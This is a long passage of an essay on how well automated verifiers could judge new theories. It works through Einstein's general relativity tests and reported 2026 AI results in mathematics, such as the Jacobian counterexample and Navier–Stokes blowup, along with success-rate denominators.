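Crupi (2023), in *The case of early Copernicanism*, argues that the early Copernicans nevertheless had good evidence and were not just lucky. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn sometimes appear to move backward, always when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. This has to happen if the Earth is a planet that overtakes them. In Ptolemy's system, each of the three moves on its own small circle, and the astronomer has to set the motion on each circle to match the Sun's. Crupi counts a known fact as strong support if the theory's core lets one derive it from other, independent facts, and finds nine facts that support Copernicus this way.

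A machine could run this test at any time, including in 1543. The test resembles the compression score, since one motion of the Earth replaces three separate settings. Someone must still decide which claims belong to the core and which are adjustable. Crupi accepts that the full systems were empirically indistinguishable around 1600, once both sides had set all their adjustable numbers.

### Mercury's orbit

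General relativity did much better on its first test. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, creeps forward. The pull of the other planets explains most of this motion, but astronomers in 1915 had a remainder of 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5. (An arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute.) In modern notation, the formula that Einstein presented on November 18 gives an extra advance per orbit of

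$$\Delta\phi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1-e^2)}$$

where $G$ is Newton's constant, $M$ the Sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the long axis of the orbit and $e$ its eccentricity, which measures how far it departs from a circle. For the Sun, $GM/c^2$ is 1.477 kilometers. Mercury has $a$ = 57.9 million kilometers and $e$ = 0.206, so $a(1-e^2)$ is 55.5 million kilometers. The advance is then $5.02 \times 10^{-7}$ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43 arcseconds.

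The most serious rival was Nordström's theory, in which gravity has a single component, φ. *General Relativity Revisited* (2016) quotes the physicist Abraham Pais, who called it the first logically consistent relativistic field theory of gravitation. Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed in 1914 that the theory amounts to using the metric

$$ds^2 = \phi^2\,(c^2dt^2 - dx^2 - dy^2 - dz^2)$$

Light follows paths along which $ds$ is zero. Since φ² multiplies everything in the bracket, it drops out, and light travels exactly as it would without gravity. The predictions of the theories available by the end of 1915 were:

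| Theory | Extra advance of Mercury's perihelion (arcseconds per century) | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0 | 0, or 0.87 if light falls like matter |
| Nordström | −7 | 0 |
| Entwurf (1913) | 18 | about 0.85 |
| General relativity | 43 | about 1.7 |
| Observed by 1915 | 45 ± 5 | no measurement |

A scorer with these figures would have ranked general relativity first immediately. Newton's theory is off by nine times the uncertainty, and Nordström's is further off because the effect it predicts has the wrong sign. The astronomer Hugo von Seeliger made Newton's theory fit by assuming some thin, unseen matter near the Sun, but he had to choose the amount of matter to match the observations, whereas Einstein's formula has nothing to adjust.

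The scorer would have needed some care with the other planets. In the November 18 paper, translated in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021), Einstein reports unexplained advances of 11 arcseconds for the Earth and 9 for Mars, where the formula gives 4 and 1. A program that simply counted planets would have recorded one success and two failures. Einstein replied that these orbits are so nearly circular that the points closest to the Sun are hard to locate. His printed error estimates support this. After multiplying by the eccentricity, the drift is 8.48 ± 0.43 for Mercury, 0.10 ± 0.13 for the Earth and 0.75 ± 0.35 for Mars, so only Mercury's is clearly above zero. A program could have worked this out if given the uncertainties.

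So the story of Copernicus fits the unfinished version of Einstein's theory, but not the finished one, which beat its rivals within days. In June 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used the unfinished version, the Entwurf equations, to calculate the advance of Mercury's perihelion. They got 1,821 arcseconds, and Einstein wrote "independently checked" next to the figure. But they had made the Sun's mass ten times too large, and the result depends on the square of the mass. The equations actually give 18 arcseconds. Einstein kept quiet about the result and continued working on the theory for two more years.

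Janssen and Renn think this was perfectly rational, since a theory that explains part of an anomaly isn't in serious trouble. Weinstein (2022) suggests in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* that Einstein expected further terms to explain the rest of the anomaly. He wrongly believed that the theory had passed a closely related test on rotating frames.

Whether a machine would have kept the Entwurf theory depends on the kind of verifier. One that required agreement within the observational error would have rejected it, along with the metric and most of what became general relativity. One that ranked theories by how close they came to the observed 45 arcseconds would have put it first, because it missed by 27 arcseconds, while Newton's theory missed by 45 and Nordström's by 52. Programs like AlphaEvolve rank candidates, so on this point they do better than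 Patel's argument suggests. But they can only rank theories that give a number to compare, and the principle of equivalence gave none for Mercury in 1907.

### The eclipse of 1919

Einstein's theory gave the 43 arcseconds in Mercury's orbit, but a different theory might have given the same figure for other reasons, and the match did not establish that light bends. Einstein's and Nordström's theories both predict the reddening of sunlight, so observing it could not decide between them. Of the two, only Einstein's predicts that starlight bends near the Sun, but astronomers needed a total eclipse to see stars that close to it.

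Astronomers nearly measured the bending of starlight by the sun before Einstein had correctly predicted its size. He urged the Berlin astronomer Erwin Freundlich to look for it, and Freundlich went to Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped him. Einstein's theory at the time, the Entwurf theory, predicted half the true value. According to *The Einstein-Nordström Theory* (2012), Einstein had told Freundlich that January that he trusted his own theory, although he found Nordström's more natural. Good photographs from Crimea would have refuted both theories.

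In May 1919, British expeditions organized by Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed an eclipse from Brazil and the island of Príncipe to measure how much the Sun deflects starlight. The best instrument in Brazil gave 1.98 arcseconds, with a probable error of 0.12, and Príncipe gave 1.61 ± 0.30. A second telescope in Brazil gave about 0.93, close to the value expected if light falls like matter. Its images were blurred, and the astronomers had good reasons to give them little weight. A program that averaged all three results without knowing about the blur would have produced a less clear result. *Conformal transformations and Nordström's scalar theory of gravity* (2010) explains that the 1919 observations ruled out Nordström's theory, whatever one thought of the evidence from Mercury's orbit, because no version of the theory bends light.

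### Checks that need no telescope

Einstein had three other requirements that a theorist could test on paper. The easiest to automate is conservation of energy and momentum, which computer algebra can check in moments. But a theorist can build conservation in from the start, as Einstein did with the Entwurf equations, so passing this test is only weak evidence that a theory is true.

The Newtonian limit is harder to check. A program can expand the equations for weak fields and slow bodies, but it also needs a criterion for what counts as recovering Newton's theory. According to Janssen and Renn, Einstein rejected good equations on this test because he expected space to be flat in that limit, and it took the Mercury calculation to change his mind. A program that compared predicted orbits and ignored the form of the metric would be safer, but someone would have to think of specifying the test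 that way.

To test a theory for general covariance, a program only has to check how each term changes under a change of coordinates. But this test excludes almost nothing. Erich Kretschmann pointed out in 1917 that any theory can be written in covariant form with enough ingenuity, and Einstein and Fokker had already done this for Nordström's. Nordström's theory also conserves energy and reduces to Newton's. According to *The two-body problem*, Nordström's theory and general relativity are the only known theories in which even bodies with strong gravity of their own fall alike. A program that ran all these checks perfectly would have passed both of them and failed the Entwurf theory, which was much closer to the truth than Nordström's.

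### The hole argument

The hole argument, which turned Einstein against covariant equations in 1913, starts with a region of spacetime that contains no matter, the "hole", and a solution $g(x)$ of covariant equations, which assigns a metric to each set of coordinates $x$. If we smoothly relabel the points inside the hole and leave the labels outside alone, the same field has the values $g'(x')$ in the new labels $x'$. Because the equations are covariant, these values also satisfy them.

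The functions $g'$ can also be used with the old labels. Because the equations have the same form in either set of labels, $g'(x)$ is also a solution. The matter is unchanged, because the hole contains none and nothing outside it has moved. But $g(x)$ and $g'(x)$ differ inside the hole, so the same matter allows two gravitational fields, which Einstein could not accept.

Suppose two light rays cross in the hole at the point labeled 3 in the first solution and at the point labeled 5 in the second. In both solutions the rays cross, a clock at the crossing shows the same time, and no observation can detect the labels. The solutions differ physically only if the labels stand for real places. In the Mercury paper, Einstein was still only guessing that such solutions differ in form and not in physics, and the physicist Paul Ehrenfest teased him by calling this passage an "incantation".

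The mathematics of the hole argument is correct, so a proof checker would have accepted it. The mistake was to assume that different functions describe different physical situations. A verifier with that assumption in its rules would have rejected every covariant theory, including the right one, however long the search continued.

### When good ideas are rare

Verifiers also make the opposite mistake and accept a theory that is false. Tao recalled that Johann Bode, inspired by Kepler, found a simple numerical pattern in the distances of the six known planets from the Sun. The pattern correctly predicted the distance of Uranus, and then of the asteroid Ceres. But its prediction for Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846, was far off, and the pattern turned out to be a fluke. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance to the length of its year, is true, although it was also based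 on six planets.

How much such flukes matter depends on how many wrong ideas go through the test. Let $b$ be the base rate, the share of proposed ideas that are correct. Let $s$ be the share of correct ideas that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of wrong ideas that it accepts. Then the share of accepted ideas that are correct is

$$\frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

As a rough illustration, suppose that wrong theories of gravity predict anything from 100 arcseconds backward to 100 forward for Mercury, all equally likely. The range from 40 to 50 covers 5 percent of that, so the Mercury test has a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If correct theories always pass, the share of accepted theories that are correct is:

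| Base rate | $f$ = 5 percent | $f$ = 1 in 1,000 | $f$ = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 29% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.1% | 50% |

A verifier stops being useful roughly when its false-positive rate exceeds the base rate, the share of ideas that are correct. The base rate in the second row is close to the 1 to 2 percent success rate that Tao reported for AI tools on Erdős problems. At that rate, a verifier that wrongly passes 1 idea in 1,000 is excellent. If only one idea in a million is correct, 999 of every 1,000 ideas that the same verifier passes are wrong. Lean passes so few bad proofs that it remains useful to mathematicians even at very low base rates, provided that the formal statement is the intended one.

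This is why Einstein could reasonably trust a theory that matched Mercury's 43 arcseconds, but we should not trust a search program's theory on the same evidence. Einstein tested a handful of theories, each of which he had strong reasons to take seriously. If a program tried a million, about 50,000 wrong ones would pass. More tests would help, because the false-positive rates of independent tests multiply. Five tests as good as Mercury's would bring the combined rate below one in a million, but physicists had only one in 1915.

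The program can't solve this just by using a stricter test, because strict tests reject theories that are right but unfinished. To keep the Entwurf theory, it would have to accept misses of up to 27 arcseconds in either direction instead of 5. Under the same assumptions, that raises the false-positive rate from 5 to 27 percent. If one theory in every 1,000 is good, about 0.4 percent of accepted theories would be good, down from 2 percent.

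## What AI proved and disproved in mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, where checking stays reliable even when good ideas are rare, AI systems failed on thousands of open problems in 2026 and still settled several of the most famous ones. Mathematicians had wanted three kinds of answer: a counterexample that breaks a conjectured rule, an algorithm that beats a supposed speed limit, or a proof that something holds in every case. Apart from the work on the Riemann hypothesis, the main results were:

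| Date | Problem | Outcome | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | Erdős's unit distance conjecture | False | Counterexample |
| July 19 | Jacobian conjecture | False in three or more dimensions | Counterexample |
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes problem | Smooth flows can break down | Counterexample |
| October 6 | 372 open problems | 63 percent fully solved | Mostly proofs |
| October 26 | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False | Algorithm |
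| November 23 | VP versus VNP | They differ | Proof |
| November 24 | Speed of matrix multiplication | Exponent is exactly 9/4 | Algorithm and proof |
| December 2 | Invariant subspace problem | The answer is no | Counterexample |

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian counterexample is the result that most resembles a search over a defined space. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (u, v) = (x, y + x²) is easy to undo, because x = u and y = v − u². A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches small regions around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map can be undone for nearby points. The conjecture, open since 1939, was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original map everywhere.

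On July 19 Levent Alpöge posted a map in three variables that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had found. The formulas are short if u stands for 1 + xy and w stands for u²z + (3u + 1)y². The map then sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

$$f_1 = uw$$

$$f_2 = y + 3xw$$

$$f_3 = x\,(2 - 3xy - x^2 z)$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map can't be reversed. A patient reader can confirm both facts by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified the map in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Leaving any extra coordinates unchanged extends the counterexample to every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open (*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

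The formulas don't show why they work. Tao calls the work of explaining, simplifying and absorbing a proof after someone has found it "proof digestion", and he did this for the counterexample in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). His version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) comes from three different pairs, since any of its three factors can be L, so the map from pairs to cubics has no overall inverse.

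The map has a local inverse as long as L and Q have no common root. Suppose L is t − 1 and Q is (t − 2)(t − 3), and the roots of their product shift slightly to 1.01, 1.99 and 3.02. L's root must now be 1.01, because a small shift couldn't have moved it from 1 to 1.99. The counterexample needs a map that has local inverses but is three-to-one overall.

The dimensions still don't match the conjecture, because a pair (L, Q) has five coefficients and a cubic has four. Tao removes one dimension from the pairs by requiring their resultant, a number that is zero only when L and Q share a root, to equal 1. Setting the cubic's t² coefficient to 1 then removes one dimension from both the pairs and the cubics, leaving three each. The allowed pairs now form a curved three-dimensional shape inside a five-dimensional space, whereas the conjecture is about ordinary, flat space. But this shape is equivalent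 to ordinary three-dimensional space, with polynomial formulas converting between the two in both directions, which Tao calls a miracle. He proved this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

A blind search had no chance of finding the map. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a general map of degree seven has 360 coefficients, and making the determinant constant imposes 1,329 equations on them. When multiplied out, Claude's map has only whole-number coefficients, from −3 to 12. Trying every degree-seven map with whole-number coefficients in that range would take about $10^{433}$ attempts. This was still a search in the formal sense, because the set of possible maps and the test for a correct answer were both well defined, but nearly all the work must have gone into deciding where to look.

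Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, wrote that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, showed that very elementary mathematics is enough to reach a counterexample without AI. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Speyer with a geometric explanation, given four days after the announcement, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Gao extended this to families of counterexamples in every dimension above two. So the solution used familiar objects, which experts were able to recognize within days.

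People played a small part in the discovery. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem to Alpöge, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Anthropic says the prompt included encouragement. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* that it was not a one-line prompt.

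Disproving the Jacobian conjecture then made it easier to find counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture, which concerns averages of polynomials in normally distributed random variables. The Gaussian Moments Conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture, so it had to be false as well. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro found a counterexample in four variables after being told only that the Jacobian conjecture had failed and asked for a small counterexample. Claude Fable 5 examined that example and found another in three variables.

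### Counterexamples that need a proof

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2n. Erdős showed that a suitably rescaled grid does slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs grows no faster than $n^{1+o(1)}$, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n increases.

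In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture with sets of n points that have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs at distance one, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n. Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries create many more differences of length one. It used two tools from algebraic number theory, infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, to prove that suitable systems exist.

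A program that scored sets of points by counting pairs would have missed this counterexample. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the model's δ as roughly $10^{-38}$. With δ that small, the guaranteed number of pairs doesn't reach 2n, which a plain square grid achieves, until n has about $3 \times 10^{37}$ digits. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised δ to 0.014, which lowers that threshold to 22 digits. The model had to find the counterexample by reasoning about infinitely many cases at once.

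Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Outside mathematicians then checked it and wrote a companion paper. They were impressed mainly by the use of deep number theory in elementary geometry, though the number theory was already well known. "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming," Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). Several experts thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically richer, since such proofs usually need totally new insights that also help with other problems.

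The invariant subspace counterexample of December is even harder to check by substitution. An operator here is a rule that transforms the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. Doubling every width and halving every height, for example, moves most lines through the origin but maps the horizontal axis into itself. In a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions, every operator maps some smaller space, containing more than the origin, into itself. The question was whether this also holds for every bounded operator on Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space, if the smaller space must contain its own limit points. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal Anthropic model found a bounded operator that maps no such smaller space into itself.

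The Jacobian map can be verified by showing two inputs with the same output, but verifying this operator requires ruling out infinitely many possible subspaces. The paper, which is under Claude's name, rules them all out in five pages. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and proof checkers accepted a formal version.

### A fluid that breaks down

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, treated as continuous instead of made of molecules. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed could grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity, or blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B state that flows stay smooth, while C and D state that some flow breaks down.

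OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D. In the proof, a smooth force sets a fluid at rest spinning in a vortex that shrinks, stretches into a thin strand and speeds up without limit.

Rough arithmetic shows how this is possible with finite energy, although the real vortex has a different shape. Suppose the motion goes through stages, each in a region half as wide as the last and at twice the speed. The volume falls to an eighth while the square of the speed rises fourfold, so each stage has half the energy of the one before, and the total stays finite. Crossing half the distance at twice the speed takes a quarter of the time, so infinitely many stages fit into a finite time. But the acceleration and friction terms in the equations grow eightfold at every stage. The outside force has to supply whatever is left after these terms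 cancel, so it can stay smooth only if they cancel almost perfectly at every stage.

Experts trace the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they layered infinitely many well-behaved flows to make a new flow with a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, which leave out friction. The force they used was too rough to meet the prize conditions, and the remaining step was to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

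Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working along the same lines with several AI models, and announced results on closely related problems twelve hours before OpenAI. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says it started its work because of a rumor but saw none of theirs. Bubeck acknowledged that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, Scientific American reported, but said that OpenAI's model had solved its version of the Euler problem by a totally different method.

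According to OpenAI, it set groups of agents to work on September 1 on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Some groups received the versions of Navier–Stokes that would need a proof, and others received those that would need a disproof. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a version of the Euler problem that has no outside force. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used another AI system, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

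The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached its proof about 88 hours after the start. By then, its agents had sent 2.7 million messages and written roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta. People supplied no mathematics beyond the problem statements, according to OpenAI, but they decided where to concentrate the effort. The agents were developing an argument, guided by a strategy already in the literature, and had no catalogue of flows to search and score.

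### Algorithms

Multiplying two square matrices, or tables of numbers, is one of the most common operations in computing. For matrices with n rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though it requires more additions. The method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can be applied to blocks of a larger matrix, then to blocks within those blocks. The number of multiplications then grows like $n^{\log_2 7}$, or about $n^{2.81}$.

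The smallest possible exponent is called ω. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and by 2024 researchers had shown that it was below 2.372. On October 6 OpenAI released an algorithm that lowered this upper bound to 9/4. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that a November proof showed no algorithm can have a lower exponent. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that ω was 2. The proof surprised him more than the algorithm, because he had never expected proving that ω is above 2 to be much easier than proving that P ≠ NP.

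Small versions of this problem suit search with a verifier well. A scheme like Strassen's consists of 84 coefficients, and a program can check it by multiplying out the symbols. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a scheme for four-by-four matrices of complex numbers that uses 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method. But applying that scheme to blocks within blocks lowers the exponent only to 2.79. One way to reach 9/4 with a single scheme would be to multiply 256-by-256 matrices with 262,144 multiplications, but such a scheme has more than 50 billion coefficients, too many to find by adjusting them and keeping the changes that improve the score. A result about ω requires a construction for arbitrarily large matrices and a proof of how the number of multiplications grows.

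The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is similar. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has three parts, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every choice for n variables takes $2^n$ steps, and better algorithms had reduced this to about $2^{0.39n}$. The hypothesis was that there is a limit to such improvements, so that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case for some fixed c above zero. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

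OpenAI's algorithm takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, which means the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows. A running time of $2^{n/\log_2 n}$, for instance, has an exponent of about n/10 with a thousand variables and about n/20 with a million. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's proof came with a Lean version and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and said that an internal Claude model had found its core on October 16 without human input.

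Scoring candidates by running them, as AlphaEvolve does, would not have worked here, because times measured on any finite set of inputs are compatible with exponential growth on larger ones. Only a proof covering all inputs settles the question, so Lean or a mathematician had to check it, and a search could not have relied on a score that improved step by step.

### Proofs about every case

Proofs that something is impossible are the results least like a search through candidates. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. Its permanent is the same expression with a plus sign, ad + bc. For a large n-by-n matrix, the determinant is easy to compute, but the best known method for the permanent takes roughly $2^n$ operations. The conjecture that VP and VNP are different, from the late 1970s, was that the permanent can't be computed easily, meaning with a number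 of additions and multiplications that stays below some fixed power of n.

Anthropic and then OpenAI proved this on the same day in November. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound on the number of operations as

$$e^{\,c\,(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant c. (OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3.) Since $n^k$ equals $e^{k \log n}$, the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but it takes its time. If c is 1, it overtakes $n^{10}$ only when n has more than 400 digits. Even so, it excludes every small arrangement that anyone could ever think of, and no program can list those and test them.

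For such a problem, the only defined search space is the set of possible proofs, and Lean gives no partial score to an approach that is nearly right. This space is less restrictive than the sets of numbers or formulas in earlier examples, because a Lean proof can introduce new definitions. In principle, the system can therefore invent a concept during a search and use Lean to check what follows from it, but Lean can't check whether the concept is worth keeping.

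Two other proofs came in the autumn. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean certificate, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that, for a range of optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is intractable in the worst case. In November, an AI also proved a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that it rules out a class of quantum speedups that most experts already didn't believe in.

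### Who did the checking during the search

Anthropic's August account of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis describes a division of labor most clearly. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the problem. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner, who mostly contributed messages like "keep going", told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model with their own tasks. Two of them developed the key ideas, and 13 contributed ideas to those two. Another 30 tried and failed to come up with something new, 13 checked arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. Together they proved a weaker result about the hypothesis.

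Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October 6 results came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The results came from the model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

In several of these cases, the proofs were translated into Lean only after they were finished. For Navier–Stokes, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating the agents' finished proof. Claude's subagents refereed one another's arguments and ran thousands of numerical checks before the Lean version was produced. OpenAI says the model behind the unit distance result had no special machinery for searching through proof strategies. So the systems mostly used their own judgment to choose which unfinished arguments to pursue,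 although training on checkable problems probably helped form that judgment.

Tao had said in March that AI tools couldn't make partial progress on a problem and continue from there. In September, agents progressed from the Euler equations to Navier–Stokes, with help from people who noticed that the first could be used to reach the second. The October release also contains a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that this proof depends on two other new results from the same release. Mathematicians had been stuck because they couldn't find the right kind of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and the model found a way that didn't require one. At least within mathematics, then, the systems can build on their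 own partial results.

### Failures and denominators

In February, mathematicians in a project called First Proof published ten research questions that they had answered but whose answers were unpublished, and gave AI systems a week to solve them. In the team's own test, systems including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink confidently wrote proofs for all ten, but only two survived expert review, according to The Sociable. OpenAI entered an unreleased model and at first thought it had solved six. It later reduced this to perhaps five, and its researchers had prompted the model along the way without keeping clear records, The Stack reported. Counting every entrant, AI solved more than half of the questions with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

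"AI solved half of First Proof" and "AI got two out of ten" are both fair descriptions of the same test. The first counts every problem that any system solved, with or without help, while the second counts only those that models solved without help from specialists. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Solvers to Research* that First Proof later became a larger evaluation, which assesses correctness, exposition and attribution separately. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paid for this evaluation, which tests their systems.

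The October release is the best source for a denominator, because OpenAI said how many problems it had tried. Leech and colleagues give the figures:

| Stage | Number of problems | Share of all attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | about 4,000 | 100% |
| In the release | 372 | 9% |
| Fully solved | about 234 | 6% |
| With a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |

Another 27 percent of the 372 were solutions of special cases. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which is normal for research mathematics. Nobody had confirmed by then that the formal statements in Lean matched the original problems. A success rate of 6 or 9 percent on important open problems is very high by the standards of March, when Tao put the rate at 1 or 2 percent for problems on the Erdős list, but the two lists are different, so the ratio between the rates doesn't measure progress.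 OpenAI had reported a rate of 45 percent in an earlier announcement.

Counting failed attempts raises the cost per result. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result used between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result is about eleven times that. OpenAI described *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it published in August, as a selection, and in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi made the same point about a figure of $2,000. The September effort covered all six Millennium problems then open and solved one, Navier–Stokes. More than half of its roughly 300 billion tokens went to work other than that solution.

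Publishing only successes weakens conclusions about which kinds of problem AI can solve, though not the claim that an AI can solve a given problem. In August, Schneier and Rafi found two kinds of success, counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Only 78 of the 372 October results (21 percent) are counterexamples, so counterexamples had looked more typical than they were.

The same caution applies to new concepts. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 problems required a substantial new concept, and the model solved 1.2 percent of those and 12 percent of the rest. It would have solved 12 problems that required a new concept and 360 that didn't, so about 3 percent of its solutions would contain one. Readers of the release could not tell from the 372 successes alone whether AI rarely invents concepts or mathematics rarely needs them. To find out, someone would have to work through the more than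 3,600 failures and judge what each one was missing.

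## Did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis need new concepts?

Mathematicians had expected for decades that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need new ideas, so the proof is a better test of whether AI can help create new concepts than most of the year's results. Either the proof contains a new concept that an AI helped to create, or experts misjudged what the problem required and may be making the same mistake about other problems.

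### The hypothesis

For s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, for well-understood reasons. All its other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. According to an August paper by Claude, Bernhard Riemann called this very likely in an eight-page memoir of 1859, but did not pursue a proof because the memoir didn't need one.

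The zeros control how regularly the primes occur. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is too high by only 38,263. Each zero adds a wave to the error in the estimate for primes below $x$, and if the zero has real part β, its wave grows roughly like $x^\beta$. If every β is 1/2, the error never gets much larger than the square root of $x$, which is a million when $x$ is a trillion. A single zero with real part 0.9 would eventually produce far larger errors. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), so a proof of it confirms them all.

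### Why experts expected new mathematics

In the 1940s André Weil proved a similar statement about equations in finite number systems. He treated the solutions of an equation as points on a curve, and worked on the surface formed by multiplying the curve by itself. To make the argument rigorous, he had to rewrite the foundations of algebraic geometry. Nobody knew what the corresponding surface would be for ordinary whole numbers, so it was reasonable to expect that a proof would first need a new kind of geometry. In February, *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey, still outlined a geometric strategy. Its numerical evidence was that, using only the primes below 13, its method approximated the first 50 zeros with errors between $10^{-3}$ and $2.6 \times 10^{-55}$.

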